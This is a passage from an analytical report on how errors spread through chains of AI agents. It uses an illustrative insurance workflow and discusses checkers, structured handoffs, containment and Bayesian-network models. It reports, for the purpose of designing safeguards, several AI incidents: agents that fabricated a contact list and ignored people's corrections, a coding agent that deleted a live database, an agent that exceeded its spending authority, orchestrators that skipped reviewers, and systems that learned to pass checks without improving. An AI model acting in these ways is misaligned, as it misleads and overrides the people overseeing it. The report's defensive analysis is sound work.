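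### What makes a check independent?

*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the value of a checker as a likelihood ratio. For a decision that the checker accepts,

odds that it is right = odds before the check × (1 − f)/(1 − c),

where c is the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of right decisions multiplies the odds by about 2.4. A second reviewer would multiply them by 2.4 again, but only if her chance of missing an error were the same whether or not the first reviewer had missed it.

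Using different AI models may help, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, cites a comparison of more than 350 models. When two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement may be chance if the questions had few plausible wrong answers, but it's still a poor reason to count two models' votes as separate evidence. In Dastidar's spreadsheet test, a separate checker rescued more tasks than the original model did when it checked its own work, which suggests that self-checking is even less reliable.

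Agents built on different models can also be misled by the same bad evidence. The Gradient Institute describes an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. More diverse models would not have helped much, since every agent was looking at the same misleading file.

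The most independent checker is often a program that repeats a calculation or compares two values. But it can only check what someone has defined exactly, and it may duplicate work that a person already does well. The insurance reviewer already catches 95% of arithmetic errors, so a calculator that caught all of them would reduce the share of claims with a missed coverage error only from 1.2% to 1.125%. Its main benefit would be to give her more time to check exclusions.

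A program would help much more at the payment stage, which nobody checks. If it compared the amount and recipient of each payment with the reviewer's approval and caught every mismatch before the money left, wrong outcomes would fall from 9.8% to 7.0% of claims. This assumes that all the payment agent's errors are such mismatches.

### Handoffs that carry the evidence

Agents often pass one another free text, and the receiver has to guess whatever the sender left out. The Gradient Institute gives the example of a contractor who asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot forwards an accurate summary that doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a structured form, the airport field would be empty, and the booking agent would stop and ask.

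Such a form has typed fields, which each accept only one kind of value, like a date or a whole number. Software can reject a form with a missing or impossible value. But it would accept the clerk's "2" for the number of damaged rooms, because 2 is a valid whole number. The handoff has to include where the number came from to expose that error.

| Part of the handoff | Entry for the room count |
|---|---|
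| Value | 2 |
| Source | The clerk's form |
| How it got there | Default value; the clerk never edited the field |
| Independent evidence | None |
| Unresolved doubt | Nobody has asked the policyholder |

This record also keeps the reviewer from counting a repeated claim as confirmation. Suppose she initially thinks one damaged room and two are equally likely, and an independent report of two rooms is four times as likely if two really were damaged. One such report makes her 80% confident that two were. If she finds "2" in both the summary and the decision and treats them as separate reports, her confidence rises to 94%. The provenance shows that both came from the same form, so they count as one report at most. Her confidence should be below 80%, because the form's "2" was an unedited default and so is weaker evidence than an independent report.

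Ordinary software should write as much of this record as possible, because an AI agent could invent a source as easily as a fact. The Gradient Institute describes taint tracing, which tags each piece of data with its origin and carries the tag through every later stage. A confidence score is less dependable, because LLMs often misstate their confidence. The form should also accept "unknown", because an agent that has to fill every field may guess.

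The Gradient Institute ranks structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures, but the travel example only illustrates them and doesn't test them. Better evidence comes from I-PASS, a handoff programme for hospital doctors changing shifts. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats back the main points. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a trial in nine hospitals with 10,740 admissions.

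| | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable injuries per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes per patient for a spoken handoff | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The trial compared each hospital's results with its own earlier results, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. But injuries that no handoff could have prevented stayed about the same, which makes it more likely that I-PASS caused much of the improvement. The size of the effect in other hospitals is less certain. Errors fell significantly in six of the nine hospitals, and excluding the two hospitals with the highest initial error rates reduces the overall fall from 23% to about 13%. Medication errors, which made up almost half of the total at the start, hardly changed. The hospitals also trained and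 observed their doctors, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the form.

Better handoffs don't always measurably improve results. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine handoff elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly. Getting people to keep using the form is another problem. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which an electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Compliance should be easier with AI agents because software can reject every incomplete form, though it can't ensure that the entries are correct.

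### Limiting the damage

Containment limits the damage from errors that get through. The simplest method is to give each agent only the permissions it needs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database, which it could not have done without permission to delete it. The Gradient Institute also recommends caps on spending and on the number of agents, time limits after which an agent shuts down, and a stop command that reaches both an agent and any agents it has started.

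Stop conditions are especially useful against errors that affect many cases. If the insurer uses its new form for 100 claims and then pauses until someone checks a sample, the faulty default can affect at most 100 claims. Without the pause, at 240 claims a day, it could affect 4,800 claims in 20 working days.

Returning to a checkpoint, or saved state, can undo an error only if the checkpoint dates from before the error and covers everything the error has reached, including any memory that agents share. It also won't help if the restored agent still has the faulty plan or instructions, as in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues reconstructed.

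Restoring a checkpoint can't bring back money that the insurer has paid out. The insurer needs a compensating action, which offsets the earlier one, such as reclaiming an overpayment or deducting it from a later payment. Compensating actions are often incomplete, so a delay before the irreversible step can be more useful. The insurer could hold other payments for a day but send the clerk's $1,000 emergency advance at once. Most people would wait an extra day for a correct payment, but families who couldn't stay in their homes would still get help immediately.

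These controls are weaker when the agents belong to different organisations. Within one company, a manager can read every log, stop every agent and test the whole system. But suppose the insurer's agent orders repairs from a building firm's agent. The insurer can correct its own records, but it can't undo the firm's purchase of materials or inspect the agent that misunderstood the order. It has to rely on a contract, and any dispute will take as long as people or courts need to settle it.

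Structured handoffs also become less reliable between organisations, which may read the same field differently. In one of the Gradient Institute's examples, a buyer orders 18 bags of coffee for 03-07-2026, meaning 7 March, and the supplier reads this as 18 crates for 3 July. In another, a company cuts its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The delayed program in the AWS outage also acted on a check that had gone out of date.

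Organisations can reduce these risks by agreeing on definitions, keeping shared logs that nobody can secretly alter, testing their agents together, and allowing time to cancel. On the open internet, where there may be no agreement, the Gradient Institute advises companies to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. It advises them either to restrict their own agents tightly or to rely on voluntary standards, though much of the infrastructure for those standards doesn't exist yet.

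### Where should the reviewer work?

Checking early can stop errors before they spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study by Barrak of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. In these teams, a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few earlier mistakes. But if the insurer moves its reviewer earlier, the later work will go unchecked unless someone else reviews it.

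The table shows how often the insurer pays the wrong amount under different designs. The earlier assumptions still apply, including that the reviewer catches 60% of each kind of error she can see.

| Design | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|
| Reviewer after the coverage agent, sees only the summary and decision | 9.8% |
| Reviewer before the coverage agent, compares the summary with the record | 9.8% |
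| Reviewer after the coverage agent, also sees the record | 8.2% |
| The same, and she also sees photographs that reveal the clerk's errors | 6.5% |
| The same, and software compares each payment with her approval | 3.6% |

In this example, moving the reviewer doesn't reduce errors by itself, because she catches 60% of one agent's errors in either place. In a real chain, the insurer should put her where errors are most common or most costly. A method such as Yu and colleagues' REPA could help find that place. Giving her more documents reduces errors only if she has time to read them.

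Suppose she still spends ten minutes per claim, divided equally among errors by the clerk, the extraction agent and the coverage agent. By the earlier relation between time and catch rate, she catches 26% of each kind instead of 60%. Without the payment software, 9.3% of outcomes are then wrong, hardly better than before she had the documents. To catch 60% of each kind, she needs 30 minutes per claim, so she can review only 16 claims a day instead of 48. The payment software needs none of her time, so the insurer should probably install it first.

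### The price of extra checks

Using several checkers can delay many correct decisions. Suppose an insurer has three independent checkers, and each catches 60% of wrong decisions and objects to 5% of correct ones. The insurer can choose how many objections are needed to delay a claim.

| Objections needed | Wrong decisions held up | Right decisions held up |
|---|---|---|
| One | 93.6% | 14.3% |
| Two | 64.8% | 0.7% |
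| Three | 21.6% | 0.01% |

If 3% of decisions are wrong, the first rule delays about five right decisions for every wrong one. That may be acceptable for a large payment that the insurer could never recover, but not for a small one that it could correct next month. Requiring two objections catches only slightly more errors than a single checker would, but causes far fewer false alarms. A check that can't stop anything helps little, as Xie and colleagues found when they removed their message-checking program's ability to block.

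A strict checker may also become less useful over time through optimisation, an effect that *Odds Law* discusses. A system rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing better work. The insurer should therefore measure its agents' accuracy against the facts of each claim, not by how often the reviewer approves their work.

### When is a single agent better?

Every handoff can lose information, so the simplest safeguard may be to remove one. The Gradient Institute's first suggestion for preventing cascading errors is to consider whether a task needs an autonomous agent or whether a fixed workflow with an LLM would do. In consultations with companies, the institute also found that deliberately built multi-agent systems were still rare in mid-2026. Companies that did split work into stages often passed on the whole original request, which left little room for misunderstanding.

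The insurer could replace the extraction and coverage agents with one agent that reads the clerk's record and decides the claim. If the reviewer sees the record in both designs and catches 60% of the AI agents' errors, the single agent is better as long as it errs on fewer than about 6% of claims, roughly the combined error rate of the two agents it replaces. It may also be faster, because it avoids the coordination overhead that hindered Kim and colleagues' teams in Minecraft.

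Meyerson and colleagues succeeded with the opposite design, dividing one task among more than a million agents. They argue that an agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up with earlier work. Their handoffs lost nothing that mattered, because each agent received a complete description of the puzzle's current position. Insurance claims can seldom be described so completely. Separate agents can still safely add up invoices or check dates, because a few typed fields hold everything they need. But whether an exclusion applies may depend on a remark that the policyholder made to the clerk and that no summary would keep, so the agent that decides should read the original record.

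## Can the representations be combined in one model?

So far the insurer has needed a separate calculation for each question about its chain. The table compares the main approaches. "Partly" means that an approach can include a feature if the analyst adds states or assumptions, and "in words" means that the analyst can describe the feature but gets no probability.

| Approach | Question it answers | Data it needs | Kinds of error | Dependence | Loops | Human capacity | Irreversible effects |
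|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series formula | How often does every step succeed? | Each step's success rate when the earlier steps were right | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Markov chain | How often, and how soon, does a run succeed? | Traces of successful and failed runs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Response maps | How does each agent change an error? | Paired runs with and without a planted error | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
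| Cascade models | How far can one error spread? | Who reads whom, and how readily agents adopt and drop errors | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Control structures | Which combinations of actions are unsafe? | Design documents and expert knowledge | In words | In words | Yes | In words | In words |
| Episode records | Where did an error enter, and who reused it? | Full traces | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

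The approaches also take different amounts of work. Yu and colleagues use about 100 measurements per agent for their response maps, because the estimates then vary only about a fifth as much as they do with five measurements. Episode records need only saved traces, but a single path may not explain the whole failure. In 26 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues reconstructed, a second, independent fault also reached the final result.

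### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can hold most of these features at once. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly influences another. The nodes with arrows into a node are its parents. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete situation:

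P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

The nodes in this network represent the state of the agents' work, rather than the agents themselves as in a workflow graph. One node might represent whether the insurance summary is right, wrong or missing a value, and its parent would be the node for the clerk's record. The network can also include causes of error that aren't passed on in messages, such as a vague manual that misleads both the coverage agent and the reviewer.

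The other approaches can supply the model's parts. A control diagram shows which nodes and arrows it needs, and the series formula is the special case where the steps form a single line and all have to succeed. The insurer could fill in the tables from paired runs, but it would have to count how often one kind of error turns into another. It couldn't directly use Yu and colleagues' scores, which aren't probabilities.

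The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. A dynamic Bayesian network can still represent feedback by repeating the diagram for each time step, with arrows from one step to the next. If the reviewer returns a decision, an arrow runs from her objection in round 1 to the agent's answer in round 2. A Markov chain is the simplest case, with one node per step. According to *Applications of Bayesian Networks and Petri Nets in Safety, Reliability, and Risk*, older methods of risk assessment have trouble with systems whose behaviour changes over time.

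### A blind spot shared by two agents

Suppose the insurer adds an AI checker built on the same model as the coverage agent. The model has a blind spot, perhaps an unusual type of policy, that affects 10% of claims. The figures are invented.

| | Inside the blind spot | Outside it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coverage agent makes an error | 21% | 1% | 3% |
| The checker would miss an error | 90% | 20% | 27% |
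| An error gets past the checker | 18.9% | 0.2% | 2.07% |

An analyst who treats the agents as independent multiplies the overall rates and predicts undetected errors in 0.03 × 0.27 = 0.81% of claims. The network adds a node for the blind spot, with arrows to both agents, and gives

0.10 × 0.21 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 2.07%.

The figure that assumes independence is too low because 70% of the coverage agent's errors fall inside the blind spot, where the checker misses the most errors. The checker would miss 27% of errors spread evenly over all claims, but it misses 69% of the errors the coverage agent makes. "High" dependence in THERP would give a similar total, 1.9%.

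A network can also be used to reason backwards from an effect to its cause. If an auditor finds an undetected error, the probability that the claim was in the blind spot is 0.0189/0.0207 = 91%. This helps the insurer decide what to fix. Making the checker perfect outside the blind spot would only lower undetected errors from 2.07% to 1.89%. A checker that also misses 27% of errors overall but doesn't share the blind spot would lower them to 0.81%.

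### A network for air accidents

The Netherlands Ministry of Transport's *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009) describes CATS, a model that combines human and technical failures in one network. The Dutch parliament had pressed for a model of the causes of air accidents after a cargo plane crashed into an Amsterdam apartment complex in 1992. The model's builders drew the sequence of events for 33 classes of accident, traced the causes of each event, and converted everything into a single Bayesian network with about 1,400 nodes and 5,000 arrows.

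CATS includes more than 100 points at which people must act correctly to avoid an accident. Separate models of flight crews, air-traffic controllers and maintenance technicians use influences such as fatigue and experience to estimate how often people fail to do so. For one class of accident, the data imply that a pilot loses track of the aircraft's position and motion on about 1 in 12 million flights. The crew then fails to keep control in 38% of these cases, so the aircraft hits the ground on about 1 in 31 million flights.

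The report also works through a small example of how a human influence affects a technical result. A system can fail in two ways, each of which requires an equipment fault and an operator who doesn't recover from it. Both operators have the same levels of training and fatigue. If they get 150 hours of refresher training over three years, their average error rate falls from 0.90% to 0.40%, and the average probability of system failure falls from 5.9 to 2.8 in 10,000. This assumes that the training changes nothing else.

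The shared influences give the operators' error rates a correlation of 0.58, but this raises the 95th percentile of the probability of system failure only from 8.4 to 8.8 in 10,000. Dependence matters much less here than in the blind-spot example, where both agents have to fail, because either operator's failure can bring the system down.

CATS needed a few thousand numbers, and experts estimated some of them. Building it used all the available data, so nobody could test its predictions against independent data. Nuclear safety has a similar problem. Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2015), in *Bayesian belief networks for human reliability analysis*, explain that the networks appeal to analysts with little data partly because they can combine different sources of information, including subjective judgement. Analysts can therefore build a network from few measurements, but the judgements in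 it may still be wrong.

### Networks for teams of AI agents

Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, built a Bayesian network for an insurance task in which four agents prepare data, build a model that predicts customers' claims, review the work and explain it. They estimated each agent's confidence from the probabilities its language model gave to the tokens it wrote. In one example, most steps had a confidence of about 80%, but the workflow as a whole had only 55%. The workflow's confidence was 87.1% when every agent had a low temperature, and 42.8% when one agent had a very high temperature and the others a medium one.

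The results also show that such a figure can be a poor guide to whether the work is right. Custers and Aslansefat tested the team on 20 datasets they had deliberately altered. With Llama 2, average confidence in the workflow was 73%, but the agents detected only 45% of the alterations. With Qwen2.5, confidence was about 60% and the agents detected 90%. When the researchers severely corrupted the claim numbers that the model was meant to predict, confidence with Qwen2.5 was 61%, slightly higher than its average on the original data. A network combines its inputs consistently, but the total won't reflect whether the work is right if the inputs don't. Custers and Aslansefat describe their network as a monitor, not a proof of correctness. It also leaves out revisions and loops, for which they suggest dynamic networks.

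### A combined model of the insurance chain

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers. It starts from the original design, in which the reviewer sees only the summary and the decision, and 9.8% of outcomes are wrong.

The control diagram comes first because it shows which nodes the network needs. It shows that the clerk can order an emergency advance, and it has no arrow for reporting the advance to the reviewer. A network based only on the path of the documents would leave out the advance. As before, 2% of claims receive an advance, and 90% of those end in an overpayment. The diagram also marks the payment as irreversible, so the model counts wrong outcomes at that step.

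The insurer then divides the errors into kinds. The clerk and the extraction agent introduce wrong facts, and the coverage agent's errors are still an equal mix of arithmetic slips and overlooked exclusions. The total doesn't change yet, because the reviewer still catches 60% of that mix.

In the model so far, every early error makes the outcome wrong. The next step is to add measurements of the agents. Suppose paired runs confirm the rates from the permeability example, where 90% of the clerk's wrong facts reach the summary and 80% of those change the decision.

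The last additions are a shared cause and the reviewer's workload. A fifth of all claims arrive on storm days, when the clerk is rushed and more families need advances. She makes errors in 7% of storm-day claims and 2% of the others, and orders advances in 6% of storm-day claims and 1% of the others, so both averages stay the same. The reviewer has five minutes per claim on storm days instead of ten. If the earlier relation between time and catch rate holds for each kind of error separately, the reviewer then catches 78% of arithmetic slips instead of 95%, and 13% of overlooked exclusions instead of 25%. Her average catch rate falls to 46%. The earlier calculation gave 37% because it treated all errors as equally hard to catch.

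| Model | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|
| Original chain | 9.8% |
| With emergency advances | 11.5% |
| With kinds of coverage error | 11.5% |
| With measured effects of wrong facts | 10.1% |
| With storms and the reviewer's workload | 10.2% |

The storms barely change the total, but the network now shows that 16.3% of outcomes are wrong on storm days and 8.6% on other days. It can also be used to compare possible improvements.

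| Change | Wrong outcomes, all claims | Wrong outcomes, storm days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 16.3% |
| A second reviewer on storm days | 10.1% | 15.9% |
| The reviewer sees earlier payments and deducts them | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| Software compares each payment with the approval | 7.4% | 13.7% |

A second reviewer would restore the ten minutes per claim but help very little, because neither reviewer could see the clerk's record or the advance. Across all claims, the software is the best single choice, but showing the reviewer earlier payments helps people with storm-damaged homes more. The separate calculations would not have shown this difference. A dynamic version of the model could also carry unreviewed claims over to the next day, since a backlog would shorten reviews even after the storm had passed.

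### Too many numbers and false precision

A node with eight parents, each either right or wrong, needs 2⁸ = 256 probabilities, one for each combination of parent states, and many of those combinations may never appear in the data. A common simplification is to assume that each parent raises or lowers the log-odds of an error by a fixed amount. The node then needs only nine numbers, a baseline and eight adjustments, but one parent's adjustment can't depend on the state of another.

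Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use this form to estimate which agents in a finished run went wrong. Each message gets one adjustment for when its sender was right and another for when the sender was wrong. The second can be negative if the receiver seems to have noticed and corrected the mistake. The researchers tested the method on teams of four small Qwen3 agents and scored it by the chance that a wrong final answer gets a higher risk estimate than a right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

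Including the messages raised this score by about 0.05 on average over a method that reads only the last agent's text. In sequential teams, carrying risk forward from every earlier agent, not just the previous one, raised it from 0.631 to 0.655. The history of a run therefore contains useful information, but these estimates are still far too weak to be used alone to decide which claims to pay. A less flexible rival method, in which a wrong sender can only increase the risk, did better in half of the mathematics and medical tests with the largest model.

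An analyst can also use bounds where a number is missing. In the blind-spot example, the coverage agent makes errors on at most 3% of claims, so undetected errors can't exceed 3%. An insurer that can tolerate that rate doesn't need to measure the dependence between the two agents. If the agents tend to fail on the same claims, the rate is also at least 0.81%, so an insurer that needs less than 0.5% can rule out this checker without that measurement.

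Sensitivity analysis shows which guesses matter. In the combined model, the payment software prevents more wrong outcomes than showing the reviewer earlier payments does, unless advances become about 1.7 times as common. The insurer can therefore choose between the two by counting advances, which is much easier than measuring how each agent treats each kind of error.

The Netherlands Ministry of Transport warns that differences of a factor of 1.5 quickly build up to orders of magnitude. If six numbers in a product are each 1.5 times too high, the result is about 11 times too high. The ministry also says that the expert opinions officials would otherwise rely on are just as uncertain, and it considers CATS most useful for comparing different measures. Using it for comparisons is sensible, but safe only if the doubtful numbers affect both options about equally. A figure such as 10.2% should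 come with a range, and the insurer should check whether its decision changes within that range.

### Models that change

A network goes out of date when the insurer replaces an agent. In principle, only the new agent's table needs measuring again, which is an advantage over a single error rate for the whole chain. But a new language model may have new blind spots, and the reviewer may trust the new agent more or less than the old one, so the tables for shared causes and for her catch rate need checking too.

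Traces from normal operation can supply much of the data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends testing whether the agents' behaviour has drifted and, if it has, dividing the traces into periods before pooling them. *Bayesian network modeling of accident investigation reports for aviation safety assessment* describes a largely automatic way to build a network from the recorded sequences of airline accidents between 1982 and 2006. The insurer could do something similar with episode records, but it would also need records of successful runs. The builders of CATS point out that accident records alone don't show how often the same equipment failed without causing an accident or didn't fail at all.

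Traces can mislead in other ways. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) points out that software frameworks differ in what they record, and that a missing record doesn't prove nothing happened. Traces also show which things occur together, not what would happen if the insurer changed one of them. If the reviewer spends longest on suspicious claims, a fitted network will associate long reviews with errors, even though giving her more time would reduce them. To learn what a change does, the insurer has to try it on some claims and compare them with the rest.

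### Workflows that draw their own graph

The hardest objection to answer is that some workflows have no fixed graph. An orchestrator may decide during a run which agents to use, what each one sees and whether anyone checks the result. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for designing both fixed workflows and ones that change during a run. If the insurer's orchestrator can skip the reviewer, a network that always includes her will overestimate how many errors she stops.

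*EAIR* (2026) studied AI teams doing company work. In one set of 240 runs, the workflow skipped the reviewer who had access to the relevant policy 149 times. The full sequence of failures, ending in an approval, occurred in only six runs because later steps usually stopped it. A model with a fixed graph would have been wrong about the route in most runs, and counting every skipped review as a failure would have overstated how often the full sequence occurred.

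The insurer can make the route a node and estimate its probabilities from traces. If the orchestrator skips the reviewer on a random 20% of claims, missed coverage errors rise from 1.2% to 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 3% ≈ 1.6% of claims. If nobody knows how often it skips her, the figure still lies between 1.2% and 3%, as long as the coverage agent's error rate stays the same. Ganguly and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating risk after a run, using the messages the agents exchanged. That suits audits, but a designer can't use it to predict which routes an orchestrator will invent.

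Neither method works well if the orchestrator can create agents that nobody has measured. In that case, the insurer can limit what the orchestrator may change. If the payment software blocks any payment without the reviewer's approval, the orchestrator can't skip her, and that part of the graph is fixed again. The orchestrator could still choose which documents she sees, so the software should also send her the clerk's record.
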